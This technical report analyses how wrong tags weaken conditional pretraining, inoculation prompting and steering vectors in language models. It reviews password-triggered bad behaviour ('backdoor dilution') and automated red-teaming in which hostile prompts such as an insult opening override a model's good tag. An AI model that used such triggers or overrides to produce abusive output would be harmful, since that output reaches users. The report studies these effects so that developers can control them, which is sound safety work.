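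Suppose a model gives 95% probability to a first token that begins only good passages and 5% to one that begins only bad passages. A temperature of 0.7 reduces the 5% to about 1.5%. Top-p sampling at 0.9 removes the bad token, because the good token's probability alone exceeds 0.9. Korbak and colleagues used both settings to generate the samples they scored. They sampled from their ordinary model in the same way, so the comparison between training methods is fair, but the scores may understate how much bad text the models had learned to write under the good tag.

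Sampling settings can do more harm to the bad tag. With 1% bad text and a 5% flip rate, the model gives the bad word a probability of 16% at such a fork under the bad tag, and a temperature of 0.7 reduces this to 9%. If the program then applies the top-p cut, it removes the bad word, because the good word alone has just over 91%. The model would never produce bad text under the bad tag, and an evaluator would conclude that it had ignored the tag.

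However, these settings can also increase the bad share. Suppose instead that good passages open with any of 1,000 equally likely words, while every bad passage opens with the same word. That word has a probability of 5%, and each good word has about 0.1%. The bad word is now the most probable token, so a temperature of 0.7 raises its share from 5% to 22%. A top-p cutoff of 0.9 alone raises it from 5% to 5.6%. Abuse that uses the same wording each time is therefore harder to suppress with these settings than varied abuse.

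An evaluator who wants to measure contamination should sample at a temperature of 1 with no truncation. Temperature and truncation change only what the model outputs. Truncation would have removed the first bad word from the output, but it can't remove that word when a user types it into the prompt.

### When every sentence has its own tag

If each sentence has its own tag, the model predicts the sentence from both the tag and the earlier sentences. The relevant base rate is then the share of bad sentences among those that follow similar text. A corpus that is 1% abusive overall may still contain arguments in which most sentences are abusive.

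With a uniform flip rate of 5%, the local contamination of the good tag is:

| Local base rate of bad sentences | Bad share under the good tag |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 95% | 50% |

The flip rate is the same in every row, but in a document where 90% of sentences are bad, almost a third of the sentences under the good tag are bad. Once the local base rate of bad sentences exceeds 1 − ε, most sentences under the good tag are bad. Contamination can therefore be low on average across the corpus but much higher in toxic documents, where users most need the good tag to work.

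Control also depends on how the developer supplies tags during generation. For toxicity and personal information, Korbak and colleagues supplied the good tag only once, at the start. The few untagged sentences in their training data were a random sample, so an ideal model's second sentence would be bad at the local base rate, and the first tag would help only because good sentences tend to follow good ones. For Python code, they blocked only the bad tag, so the model could write a new good tag before each line, and they deleted these tags afterwards. By this argument, the second method should give steadier control over long outputs, but a real model may also learn to apply one tag to several sentences.

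### Subtracting the contamination

The formula for recovering P_bad has a counterpart for P_good. Multiply the good-tag mixture by 1 − b and the bad-tag mixture by a. Both products then contain a(1 − b)P_bad, which cancels when we subtract one from the other. The coefficient left on P_good is (1 − a)(1 − b) − ab, which equals 1 − a − b, so

P_good(x) = ((1 − b) × p(x | good tag) − a × p(x | bad tag)) / (1 − a − b)

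Another way to write the same thing is

P_good(x) = p(x | good tag) + λ × (p(x | good tag) − p(x | bad tag)), where λ = a/(1 − a − b)

In this form, the correction starts at the good tag's distribution and moves further away from the bad tag's. The larger λ is, the more sensitive the result is to errors in the model's probabilities. In the balanced corpus with 5% flips, λ is 0.06 and the correction is slight. If a and b are both 45%, the denominator is 0.1 and λ is 4.5, so small errors become large ones. If a stays fixed while the denominator approaches zero, λ grows without limit. A small denominator does no harm when a is much smaller, as in the corpus with 1% bad text, where λ is only 0.003.

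Wrong estimates of a and b also cause errors. If the true a is 5% and the developer assumes 6%, passages that occur only in bad text receive negative probabilities. If the developer assumes 4%, about a fifth of the contamination remains.

The formula works for whole passages and their openings because a and b are constants there. It fails if a developer applies it separately to each next-token prediction, where the weights change with the text. Once a passage has turned abusive, for example, the model predicts much the same abusive continuation under both tags, so subtracting one prediction from the other leaves the abuse in place. A correct procedure computes the probability of each possible opening under both tags, applies the formula to those probabilities, and divides each result by the result for the opening one token shorter. Errors accumulate, so a discrepancy of 0.01 nats per token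 between the two tags becomes a factor of 2.7 after 100 tokens.

The same distinction exists for images. Na and colleagues explain that earlier corrections for generative adversarial networks could use fixed mislabelling rates because those networks learn by matching the distribution of finished images. Fixed weights are not exact for diffusion models, but they worked surprisingly well in tests. With 40% of labels wrong in a ten-class dataset, the distance between generated and real images of each class was 30.5 without correction, 16.3 with fixed weights and 15.9 with the proper weights. Fixed weights reduced overall image quality more. The corresponding distance for all classes together rose from 2.1 without correction to 3.2 with fixed weights, compared with 2.4 with the proper weights. A rough correction may be worth trying in language models too.

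### Guidance as a partial remedy

Guidance needs neither a nor b. Ho and Salimans proposed the usual version for diffusion models in 2021. It takes the model's prediction with a label and moves it further away from the prediction without one. With two tags, the equivalent for text is

log p(v) = (1 + g) × log p(v | good tag, s) − g × log p(v | bad tag, s) + constant

where g sets the strength and the constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. This resembles the exact correction, but it works on logarithms and on one token at a time.

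Suppose clean good passages open with "Thanks" or "The" equally often, and clean bad passages open with "The" or "Idiot" equally often. Both tags have 5% contamination.

| First word | Clean good text | Good tag | Exact correction | Guidance, g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 50% | 47.5% | 50% | 94.7% |
| The | 50% | 50% | 50% | 5.2% |
| Idiot | 0% | 2.5% | 0% | 0.01% |

Guidance nearly eliminates "Idiot". It also makes the harmless word "The" rare, because bad text uses it too. The output moves towards words that occur only in good text. Stronger guidance increases both effects.

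Guidance doesn't stop prompts from overriding the tag either. Where the next word clearly separates good text from bad, guidance adds g times the difference in log-odds between the tags. That difference is 5.9 nats at a flip rate of 5%. The addition is substantial but finite, so a prompt with stronger evidence still overrides the tag.

Wrong labels also weaken guidance, as Na and colleagues found with images. At the same overall image quality, guided images matched the requested class better when they first corrected the model for wrong labels. In a related experiment, they moved the corrected prediction further away from the uncorrected one and got almost no images of the wrong class. Guidance therefore seems to work best when combined with a correction for wrong labels.

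### What the ideal model leaves out

To follow the equations, a model has to keep track of w as the text grows. Real models have limited capacity, and small ones such as those of Korbak and colleagues may track w poorly, which could make the same contamination far more visible. In the extreme case, w would stay at 95% throughout, and the model would sample good or bad text independently at every fork. About 64% of passages with 20 forks would then contain some bad text, whereas an ideal model would write a wholly bad passage 5% of the time and a clean one otherwise.

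Training data is also limited, and if the tags are nearly clean, it rarely contains the good tag followed by abuse. The model then has few examples of how good text continues from there. It has to generalize from other prompts and may continue the abuse, so the infinite log-odds of a clean tag offer little protection.

The third omission is memorization. Na and colleagues cite the finding that neural networks can fit even random labels. In the corpus of 100,000 passages with 1% bad text, 50 bad passages carry the good tag by mistake. An ideal model treats them as a sample of all bad text. A model that had memorized them would reproduce those 50 under the good tag and might otherwise write less bad text than the mixture predicts. Subtraction wouldn't remove them, since the model would give them very little probability under the bad tag. Repeated text makes memorization more likely, and a classifier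 that mistags one copy of a passage will mistag every identical copy the same way.

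## Experiments that put in wrong labels on purpose

Anyone who has correct labels can check the mixture formulas by corrupting a known share of the labels, training a model on the result and measuring its behavior. *Don't Inoculate Everything* comes close to this for language models. Its experiment uses written instructions instead of the tags used in conditional training, and the researchers knew exactly which examples were good and which were bad.

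### Two pools of examples

Developers sometimes have training examples that combine a behavior they want with one they don't, such as answers that use correct financial terms to recommend reckless investments. In a method called inoculation prompting, they fine-tune the model on these examples, each preceded by an instruction such as "You give reckless financial advice", and leave the instruction out when the model is in use. They hope the model will associate the recklessness with the instruction but use the correct terms even without it.

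The researchers added a small pool of clean examples, which showed only the wanted behavior, and paired them with other prompts. Some of these prompts were neutral ("You are a helpful assistant"), some were irrelevant statements, and some asked for the opposite of the bad behavior. In this report's terms, the instruction that asks for bad behavior is the bad tag, and all the other prompts together are the good tag. Each training set had about 5,000 examples, counting repeats. Of these, 3,750 were bad, and the rest were 250 distinct clean examples repeated about five times each.

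The experiment used six setups, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and bad behaviors ranging from writing in capitals to dangerous medical advice. Each result is an average over three training runs with different random seeds.

Every request in the data had a clean answer and a bad one, so the researchers could introduce an error by replacing one with the other without changing the prompt. Bad answers in the clean pool increase a, the contamination of the good tag, and clean answers in the bad pool increase b, the contamination of the bad tag. The researchers introduced errors at rates of 5%, 25% and 50%, in each pool separately and then in both.

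Their percentages are contamination rates, measured as shares of a pool, not flip rates. The pools also differ in size, so a 5% error rate means 60 places in the clean pool, filled by about a dozen distinct examples, but about 188 places in the bad pool.

### Bad answers in the clean pool

The main measure was leakage, the average score for bad behavior, from 0 to 100, under six families of prompts that didn't ask for it. A program scored the capitals by counting letters, and language models scored the rest. The prediction column below uses the mixture formula for the good tag, (1 − a)G + aB. G comes from the run without errors, and B is 85.4, the average score of models trained only on bad examples with no special instruction.

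| Error rate | Errors in clean pool | Predicted for these errors | Errors in bad pool | Errors in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.4 | – | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 5% | 29.7 | 25.6 | 21.7 | 27.1 |
| 25% | 43.8 | 38.2 | 20.9 | 37.8 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 53.9 | 20.1 | 52.1 |

Bad answers in the clean pool raised leakage at every error rate, and at the higher rates the formula roughly predicts the size of the increase. In the capitals setup, where the scoring is most objective, it predicts a 43-point rise at a 50% error rate, and the measured rise was 41 points.

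At 5%, though, leakage rose by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.0 to 8.5), more than twice the predicted 3.1. B comes from a single ordinary assistant prompt and might be somewhat different for the six families, but even its maximum of 100 would give a predicted rise of only 3.9. About a dozen bad examples therefore raised leakage by more than their share of the pool accounts for.

A likely reason is that the clean pool teaches the model both how to answer and that the bad behavior belongs to only one prompt. The bad pool is three times as large, and a few mislabeled examples in the clean pool may be enough to let the bad pool's influence spread. Some influence spreads even without errors. Leakage was 22.4 with perfect sorting and 15.8 for models trained only on clean examples, though those models also saw twenty times as many distinct clean examples.

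Because the scores are averages, they can't show whether the bad behavior was concentrated in a few answers, as the mixture argument predicts.

Good examples were the rare class here, so the good tag was more vulnerable to errors than the bad tag, the reverse of a corpus with 1% bad text. If a classifier with a 1% error rate in both directions had to find the 250 clean examples among 4,750 bad ones, it would let through about 48 bad examples, which would make up 16% of the clean pool. Judging by the table, that would raise leakage by about 15 points. The researchers recommend selecting clean examples conservatively, which makes sense because letting in a bad example does much more harm than leaving out a clean one.

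### Clean answers in the bad pool

The formula for the good tag doesn't contain b, so clean answers in the bad pool shouldn't change leakage, and they changed it very little. Replacing half the bad pool, about 1,875 places, with clean answers lowered leakage by 2.3 points, while putting bad answers in 60 places in the clean pool raised it by 7.3 points.

The effect of b appeared under the bad tag, as predicted. When the models were instructed to behave badly, the bad behavior declined roughly in proportion to the share of bad answers left in that pool. At a replacement rate of 50%, the formula predicts about half the original effect, and the researchers drew the same straight line on their graph as a reference. They present the result as a safety technique, "backdoor dilution", because it makes the instruction less effective for someone who wants to misuse it, but it also weakens control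 for a user who wants the bad tag to work.

Another of their experiments happens to test b. They added a password to the instruction. Bad answers appeared only with the correct password, and some clean examples had the same instruction with a wrong password or none. Then they trained a comparison model on the same examples without any passwords. In that model, about 9% of the answers under the instruction were clean, so b was about 9%.

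| Bad behavior | Score with password | Comparison model | Measured drop | Predicted drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 75.1 | 66.2 | 8.9 | 4.8 |
| Capitals | 87.2 | 78.3 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Poetic style | 70.2 | 57.9 | 12.3 | 5.3 |

The predicted drop is b times the difference between the scores with and without the password. All three drops are larger than predicted, but the uncertainty is large. The intervals for flattery and capitals include the prediction, and the interval for poetic style starts at 5.7, just above it.

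The last column of the leakage table fits the theory less well. If only *a* matters for the good tag, errors in both pools should do as much harm as errors in the clean pool alone. They did less harm. At the highest error rate, leakage was 52.1 with errors in both pools and 58.9 with errors in the clean pool alone. Clean answers in the bad pool had reduced the total number of bad examples, which presumably also reduced the influence that spreads from one pool to the other.

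All of these experiments used fine-tuning, and the size of the effects could be quite different in pretraining. The models could already write well and follow instructions, and the researchers trained a small set of added weights in a single pass of 157 to 625 updates. Unlike a new tag, the instructions also had a meaning beforehand. A model that reads "You write every response in ALL CAPS" can comply without further training. I expect the difference between a and b to carry over to pretraining, because it follows from which text the model sees under which tag.

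### Why filtering depends on a and not on b

A filter deletes the text that a tagger would put under the bad tag. A share a of the remaining text is bad, so an ideal model trained on it writes bad passages at the rate a. The filter also deletes some good text by mistake, but if those mistakes are random, the good text that remains is a smaller but still fair sample of all good text. There is no bad tag for the errors that b measures to contaminate.

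An experiment that corrupts a filter can therefore test the formula for the good tag, but it can't measure a tag gap.

Losing good text still weakens the wanted behavior, and the inoculation experiments suggest roughly how much. The researchers trained some models on a full set of clean examples and others on only 250, a twentieth as many, with a twentieth of the training. Neither set contained bad answers, so the smaller set resembles the output of a filter that removes all the bad text along with 95% of the good text. The models trained on 250 examples retained 56% of the wanted behavior, on a scale where the original model is 0% and the models trained on the full set are 100%. Their leakage was also higher, about 21 compared with 16, so a shortage of good text can affect bad behavior in ways that the formula leaves out.

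Repeating the 250 clean examples until the amount of training matched raised the retained behavior to 91%, but in the financial setup, 287 of 600 answers were then too garbled to score or of doubtful quality. Models trained on the same 250 examples plus the bad pool under its own instruction retained 97%. Keeping the bad examples evidently helped because they also showed the wanted behavior.

### Flipped pairs in activation steering

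Developers can also steer a model without training it. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In contrastive steering, developers collect pairs of answers, one that shows a behavior and one that doesn't, and average the activations for each kind of answer. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector. Adding it to the activations while the model writes makes the behavior more likely, and subtracting it makes the behavior less likely.

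Wrong labels act on this vector exactly as they act on the tag gap. Let μ₊ be the true average for answers with the behavior and μ₋ the true average for those without it. If a share ε of the pairs is swapped at random, the two measured averages are

(1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ and (1 − ε)μ₋ + εμ₊

and their difference is

(1 − 2ε)(μ₊ − μ₋)

This is the retained share for a = b = ε. Apart from sampling error, the vector still points the same way, but it is shorter. Swapping 20% of pairs leaves it at 60% of its original length, and swapping 40% leaves it at 20%.

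In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Oozeer, Namjoo and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three chat models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They used 800 training pairs for each of six behaviors, including power-seeking and a wish to survive, and measured how far the steering vector moved the model's preference between two given answers. Swapping pairs greatly shortened the vector but barely changed its direction, as expected from the algebra.

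Swapping pairs necessarily shortens the vector, but behavior follows the vector's length only loosely. For most behaviors, Oozeer and colleagues found a clear loss of control once more than 20% of the pairs were swapped, and they describe steering as mostly robust below 10–20%. Yet at 20% the vector has already lost two fifths of its length. The early losses may have been hard to see because they had tuned the steering strength to work best with the clean vector, and moderate changes near a best setting often make little difference. The same could happen with tags if an evaluator uses a measure that saturates, so a model that passes a coarse test of its tags may still have lost a good part of its tag gap.

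Using ten times as many pairs made the results less variable but didn't meaningfully reduce the damage, as one would expect if the corrupted averages are converging on the wrong values. The damage is much easier to correct than it is with tags, because a developer can lengthen a vector that is too short by multiplying it by 1.67 at a swap rate of 20%, or by 5 at 40%. Oozeer and colleagues note that tuning the length could make steering almost unaffected by this kind of error. Multiplying the vector also enlarges any sampling error in it. The closest equivalent for a tagged model is guidance, which distorts the text in ways that a longer vector doesn't necessarily.

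### Image generators with flipped labels

The oldest of these tests used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. Each label names a class, such as "cat" or "seven", so a separate classifier can check whether an image belongs to the requested class.

In *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels*, Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues (2018) flipped labels in two image sets, handwritten digits and small photographs, each with ten classes. A flipped label was equally likely to become any of the other nine. They mainly studied corrected models, but they also trained ordinary ones on the flipped labels for comparison. With balanced classes, the contamination of each label equals the flip rate. The predictions below also allow for the generated images that miss the requested class even when all the training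 labels are right.

| Labels flipped | Digits of the requested class | Predicted | Photographs of the requested class | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.4% | – | 75.1% | – |
| 20% | 76.5% | 79.5% | 50.7% | 60.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 59.7% | 34.0% | 46.2% |
| 60% | 37.5% | 39.8% | 14.8% | 31.7% |
| 80% | 19.2% | 19.9% | 11.7% | 17.2% |

The formula is accurate to within about three points for digits at every rate shown, but the label had much less control over photographs than predicted. At a flip rate of 60%, a model that ignored its label would produce the requested class 10% of the time, and the actual model produced it only 14.8% of the time. Thekumparampil and colleagues judged 1,000 photographs from each model, so sampling error accounts for a few points at most.

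The photographs remained nearly as good. A standard quality score, where higher is better, fell only from 8.13 with clean labels to 7.68 at 60% noise. The model had learned to make images but not to use its labels, which is consistent with a noisy label helping too little for training to pick up. Digits are simple, so the class is a large part of what the model has to learn about them. It is a smaller part in photographs, which contain much more detail, and the same is probably true of a tag in ordinary text.

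The uncorrected diffusion models of Na and colleagues showed a similar split between overall quality and match to the requested class.

Kaneko, Ushiku and Harada (2018), in *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested ordinary conditional GANs at flip rates from 10% to 90%. They trained a classifier on the generated images, using the requested classes as labels, and tested it on real images. The classifier's accuracy fell almost linearly as the flip rate rose (correlation −0.989). This supports the predicted linear decline, but a correlation doesn't give the slope, so it doesn't test the predicted size of the decline.

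In a second condition, Kaneko and colleagues swapped the labels of cats and dogs 70% of the time, so the training examples labelled "cat" were 30% cats and 70% dogs. Here a + b is 1.4, so in theory the two labels should work, but with their meanings reversed. Given the label "cat", an ordinary model produced 35.6% cats and 55.9% dogs, a reversal somewhat weaker than predicted.

### A generator that doesn't follow the mixture

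Kaneko and colleagues also tested a popular design called AC-GAN, which responded differently. Given the label "cat" after the same 70% swap, it produced 13.4% cats and 83.9% dogs, a larger majority of dogs than among the training images labeled "cat". When labels could be flipped to any class, AC-GAN was more robust than the ordinary model.

They explain this by arguing that random flips are hard to memorize because they have no pattern, so the network learns the simpler, correct labels, whereas a consistent swap is easy to learn. The training method suggests another explanation. AC-GAN includes a classifier that learns to predict labels from images, and the generator is trained to produce images that the classifier confidently assigns to the requested label. The images most strongly associated with "cat" are still cats if flips are spread over all classes, but they are dogs if most cats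 and dogs have swapped labels. In both cases, the generator moves towards the majority class under each label instead of reproducing the proportions of classes under that label.

The mixture argument therefore applies to training that reproduces the distribution of the data, as ordinary next-token training does. It no longer applies if a developer later rewards the language model for text that a classifier rates as good. The model's output could then be cleaner than the mixture if the classifier is right about most text, or worse if the classifier is consistently wrong about some of it.

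### Cases where errors helped

In the inoculation experiments, replacing half the bad pool with clean answers reduced leakage by 9.5 points in the medical setup, 4.1 in extreme sports and 2.0 in poetic style. The other three setups showed no clear change. In the mixture model, errors under the bad tag can't improve the good setting, so the benefit must come from the imperfect separation between the two settings. The replacement also raised the share of clean answers in the whole training set from 25% to 62.5%, a much larger change than a tagger would cause by wrongly flagging a few good sentences.

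Thekumparampil and colleagues found that one of their corrected models was hard to train when the labels were fairly accurate. They made training stable by adding random label flips at the start and gradually removing them. This is evidence that wrong labels can make learning easier for a while. But because the model received information about the noise and the added flips were gone by the end, the result is little evidence about control in a model that trains on wrong labels throughout.

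### The direct test

None of the experiments above pretrains a language model on randomly flipped good and bad tags. Python style would suit such an experiment because a program can supply the correct tags. An experimenter could prepare one corpus in which half the lines are bad and another in which a tenth are bad, then train a separate model on each corpus at each flip rate. At a flip rate of 25%, the formula predicts that 50% of the tag gap would survive with the first corpus and only 21% with the second. Comparing the two would test the predicted effect of the share of bad lines, which the image experiments could not test because their classes were balanced. The results with photographs are also a reason to save copies of each model during training. If the gap starts below the prediction and grows towards it, the model is still learning what its tags mean. If the gap stops growing well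 short of the prediction, the formula overestimates how much control survives.

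## What threshold ablations in pretraining with feedback show

The pretraining experiments that Korbak and colleagues published in 2023 included an ablation, a series of training runs that differ in a single setting, in this case the threshold t at which a sentence changes from good to bad. The experiments had no deliberately flipped tags, though changing the threshold also moves passages from one tag to the other. The ablation doesn't test random mistagging, because a stricter threshold makes the model's output under the good tag cleaner, whereas random flips make it worse.

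### Three tasks and their thresholds

All the models used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. The training text for two of the tasks, avoiding offensive language and personal information, came from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, a public collection. For the third task, writing Python code that follows the official style guide, it came from 1.5 million files on GitHub.

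| Task | Tagged unit | Scorer | Condition for the good tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Sentence | Detoxify, a classifier | Probability of toxicity of at most about 0.00056 |
| Personal information | Sentence | Scrubadub, which combines pattern rules with a name recognizer | No detections |
| Python style | Line | pycodestyle, a rule checker | No violations |

In the personal-information and Python tasks, the score is minus the number of detections or violations per character. It can't be higher than zero, so zero is the strictest possible threshold. With a threshold of one detection per 100 characters, a sentence containing one name would get the good tag if it were 120 characters long, but not if it were 80.

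The toxicity threshold was also strict. Korbak and colleagues said on the online forum LessWrong that only about the safest 5% of sentences got the good tag and the rest got the bad one. Most sentences with the bad tag must therefore have been harmless.

Averaged over 4,096 samples from each model, toxicity was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the tagged model under the good tag, a reduction by a factor of about 13. Although 95% of the tagged model's training sentences had the bad tag, it still learned from them, and after fine-tuning it did almost as well as the ordinary model on a set of language-understanding tests (71.4 against 72.1).

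When asked whether larger models would behave the same way, Korbak and colleagues said they weren't sure. They thought the steady improvement with more data might be weak evidence that larger models would.

### What the ablation measured

Each run in the ablation produced two numbers. One was the misalignment score. The other was the divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model, which served as a rough measure of general ability. To calculate it, Korbak and colleagues took 4,096 texts written by GPT-3 and compared the log-probability that GPT-3 gave them with the log-probability that the small model gave them. A small difference means that the small model writes much as GPT-3 does. (For Python they used Codex, a related model for code.)

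A stricter threshold should improve the misalignment score and increase the divergence, because it leaves only the safest sentences under the good tag, and these are less varied than ordinary text. In line with this, samples from the tagged models used a less varied vocabulary than samples from the ordinary models.

Korbak and colleagues plotted the two numbers against each other in separate panels for conditional training and filtering. Judging by the axis labels, the misalignment scores lie between about 0.003 and 0.006 for conditional training and between about 0.005 and 0.010 for filtering. The choice of threshold therefore seems to have changed the score by about a factor of two, which is small compared with the factor of 13 between the tagged and ordinary toxicity models.

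However, the factors of two and 13 may come from different tasks. The ablation's scores ranged from 0.003 to 0.006, while the tagged models finished well below that, at 0.0011 for toxicity and 0.0013 for personal information. The ablation's range would better fit the Python task or shorter training runs.

The two panels also differ in that the filtering threshold applies to a document's average score, while the conditional training threshold applies to a single sentence or line. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) calls this an "unfortunate mismatch" and explains that filtering below the document level would have made it harder to generate whole documents. For toxicity, filtering kept the best 25% of documents, and the model was trained on them four times.

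They chose each final threshold for its combination of misalignment score and divergence. For personal information and Python style, they chose the strictest possible threshold, so any alternatives they tried were looser. This also fits the expectation that a stricter threshold gives a cleaner good setting, and suggests that the loss of general ability was acceptable.

### A moved threshold is not a random flip

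A stricter threshold changes tags only from good to bad, starting with the lowest-scoring passages among those tagged good. Random flips change tags in both directions, regardless of the passages' scores.

In a hypothetical corpus, 90% of passages are clean, with a toxicity score of 0.0005, 8% are borderline, with a score of 0.01, and 2% are toxic, with a score of 0.5. An ideal model trained without tags would match the corpus's average score, which is about 0.011.

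| Tagging | Average under the good tag | Average under the bad tag | Tag gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold: only toxic passages are bad | 0.0013 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Strict threshold: borderline passages are bad too | 0.0005 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Loose threshold with 5% random flips | 0.0018 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Under the good tag, the strict threshold cuts toxicity by more than half, while the flips raise it by about 40%. The two look about equally harmful if judged only by the tag gap.

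The gap narrows under the strict threshold because borderline passages outnumber toxic ones four to one in the text tagged bad. The borderline passages are tagged correctly, since the stricter threshold changes the meaning of "bad" from "toxic" to "anything doubtful".

The mixture formula correctly predicts part of this result. If we treat the toxic passages as the truly bad class, the strict threshold produces no misses, so a is 0. Borderline passages make up 80% of the text under the bad tag, so b is 0.8. The retained share is then 20%, which predicts a gap of 0.10, close to the actual 0.11. But the formula wrongly predicts that the good setting will stay at 0.0013, because it assumes that the good passages under the bad tag are a representative sample of all good passages. They are the worst of the good passages, so removing them improves the remaining good text.

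The narrowing depends on bad text being rare. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the averages on the two sides of the threshold would differ by 0.5 wherever the threshold was. The good setting would still get cleaner as the threshold became stricter. A narrowing gap therefore suggests a stricter threshold if the good setting improves, and wrong tags if it gets worse.

Very strict thresholds are also risky because they make the good tag rare, so random errors make up a larger share of the text under it. Suppose 5% of sentences should get the good tag, as in the toxicity experiment, and 5% of all tags flip at random. Of 10,000 sentences, 475 keep a correct good tag, and 475 of the 9,500 others get one by mistake, so half the text under the good tag is mislabeled. If the ordinary model's toxicity score of 0.0141 is close to the corpus average, an ideal model would score about 0.0075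 under the good tag, more than half the toxicity of ordinary training. The inoculation experiments had the same weakness, since their clean pool was also much smaller than their bad one.

This calculation assumes every sentence is equally likely to be mistagged. A real classifier would probably make most of its mistakes near the threshold, where a wrong tag changes the average very little.

### No scores under the bad tag

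Measuring the tag gap requires results under both tags, but Korbak and colleagues published results only for the good one. Both the samples for the misalignment score and the comparison with GPT-3 started from the good tag. The appendix adds worst-case scores, diversity and the threshold ablation, but no results under the bad tag. The ablation therefore can't show whether the gap widened or narrowed as the threshold changed.

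For the toxicity task, the average score of text under the bad tag can be estimated, because the corpus average is a weighted average of the scores under the two tags. If the bad tag covers 95% of sentences, the text under it must resemble the corpus as a whole. Taking 0.0141 as the corpus average again, text under the bad tag averages about 0.0148. An ideal model given the bad tag would therefore be only about 5% more toxic than a model trained without tags.

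In their forum answers, Korbak and colleagues said that the models tended to write toxic text under the bad tag, though not always, because the threshold was strict. They hadn't systematically compared the models' abilities in the two settings. The mixture argument holds if "tended to" means that toxic samples turned up now and then, but it fails for the bad tag if most samples were toxic, because the models would then have gone far beyond the text they had seen under that tag. Korbak and colleagues gave no numbers, but anyone who still has the models could find out which is true by generating a few thousand samples.

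When good text is rare, repeating the toxicity experiment with flipped tags could test the formula using only samples under the good tag. In the hypothetical case where 5% of sentences are good and 5% of tags are flipped, the predicted score under the good tag is several times higher than with correct tags. The test would be much less sensitive with a loose threshold, where the same flips raise the score only from 0.0013 to 0.0018.

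### One scorer for the tags and the results

The same programs assigned the tags and graded the models' output. Judged by those programs' scores, every tag was correct, so a and b were both zero at every threshold, and the ablation contains no mistagging to measure.

Detoxify surely makes mistakes that a human reader would notice. Suppose it gives a low score to a politely worded insult. The insult gets the good tag in training, the model learns to write similar insults under that tag, and Detoxify gives those a low score too. A reader would then find more toxic text under the good tag, but the published score would not change. Toxicity as judged by people may therefore have fallen by less than a factor of 13. Human raters, or a second classifier with different weaknesses, could check this. The problem is smallest for Python, where the checker is nearly perfect.

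Even with correct tags, the toxicity model's samples were more toxic on average than the sentences tagged good. None of those sentences scored above about 0.00056, so their average was even lower. The model's samples averaged 0.0011, at least twice as much. Wrong tags can't explain the difference, because Detoxify both assigned the tags and scored the samples.

Several other explanations are possible. The samples were up to 128 tokens long, which is enough for several sentences, and only the first sentence had its own tag. Detoxify scored the training text sentence by sentence but scored each sample as a whole, and a longer text may get a different score from its parts. The model may also not have finished learning what the tag means. An evaluator who finds more bad text under the good tag than expected should rule out these causes before blaming the tagger.

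The results over the course of training support the idea that the model was still learning. With conditional training, the misalignment score kept falling until the end, with no clear sign of levelling off. Contamination would keep the score from falling below a certain level. No such limit had appeared after 3.32 billion tokens, but because the tags exactly match the scorer's judgments, any limit would be very low. Scores from a grader that caught Detoxify's mistakes might stop improving earlier.

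### Why a missing tag does less harm

Korbak and colleagues suggest that leaving 1% of sentences untagged may have slightly improved general ability because untagged text is otherwise unlike anything in the training data, and a few untagged sentences are enough to prevent this. Their test for divergence makes this explanation plausible. In the toxicity and personal-information tasks, they put one good tag at the start of each GPT-3 text and no tags after it, whereas fully tagged training text has a tag before every sentence.

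In theory, randomly omitting tags doesn't affect the tag gap, because the sentences that keep each tag are a fair sample of those that would have had it. Removing 1% of the tags in the three-group example leaves the good setting at 0.0013 and the gap at 0.50. Flipping 1% of the tags reduces the gap to 0.33, because wrongly tagged good passages make up a third of the text under the bad tag.

An ideal model would keep the full gap even if 90% of the tags were missing at random. A real model would have fewer tagged examples to learn from, so the gap might develop more slowly. Google tagged only part of PaLM 2's training data, and Korbak and colleagues mention that the developers got good results on toxicity. This is some evidence that missing tags do little harm, but it doesn't compare them with wrong tags.

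Omitting tags could even help if a developer chose the passages well. If the 8% of borderline passages in the example had no tag, the good setting would average 0.0005 and the bad setting 0.50. This would combine the clean good setting of the strict threshold with the wide gap of the loose one. With a tagger that outputs confidence scores, a developer could likewise leave doubtful passages untagged, which would avoid many wrong tags and lose only some tagged examples.

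Korbak and colleagues chose their untagged sentences at random, so they didn't test leaving only borderline sentences untagged. Doing that would also require generating text differently, since in the toxicity task they left every sentence after the first untagged. If the untagged sentences in training were mostly borderline, the model would learn to write borderline sentences whenever a tag was missing. Putting a good tag before every sentence should prevent this.

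### Hostile prompts

A separate experiment tested how well the good setting held up against red-teaming, a search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Korbak and colleagues automated the search with InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. They began with a pool of hostile prompts and measured the average misalignment score of 512 responses to each one. They drew four prompts from the pool, favouring those with high scores, and showed them to InstructGPT as examples. InstructGPT wrote 20 new prompts, which were added to the pool for the next round. They ran ten searches of ten rounds each for every model and task. The tagged model received the good tag before each hostile prompt and couldn't produce the bad tag in its response.

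Tagging helped considerably in the toxicity and personal-information tasks, where the tagged models scored much lower after ten rounds than the ordinary models did after one. But the scores kept rising from round to round, with no clear plateau by the tenth.

The rise in scores fits the log-odds argument, which implies that a sufficiently hostile prompt can outweigh a tag, but scores would also rise for other reasons. The search keeps the most successful prompts and generates more like them, so it should make progress against any model that sometimes misbehaves. Scores also rose for the models trained on filtered text, which had no tag to override.

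Contamination is an especially doubtful explanation here, because the tags were exact by the measure that graded the responses. One of the most effective prompts against the tagged toxicity model was the start of an insult, "You're so stupid, you", and the responses to it had an average score of 0.16. A complete sentence with that opening would almost certainly have had the bad tag in training. The experimenters put the good tag before this opening, a combination the model had hardly ever seen, and the model sometimes finished the insult.

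The single worst prompts give a less favourable picture of tagging than the averages do:

| Task | Ordinary model, worst prompt | Tagged model, worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
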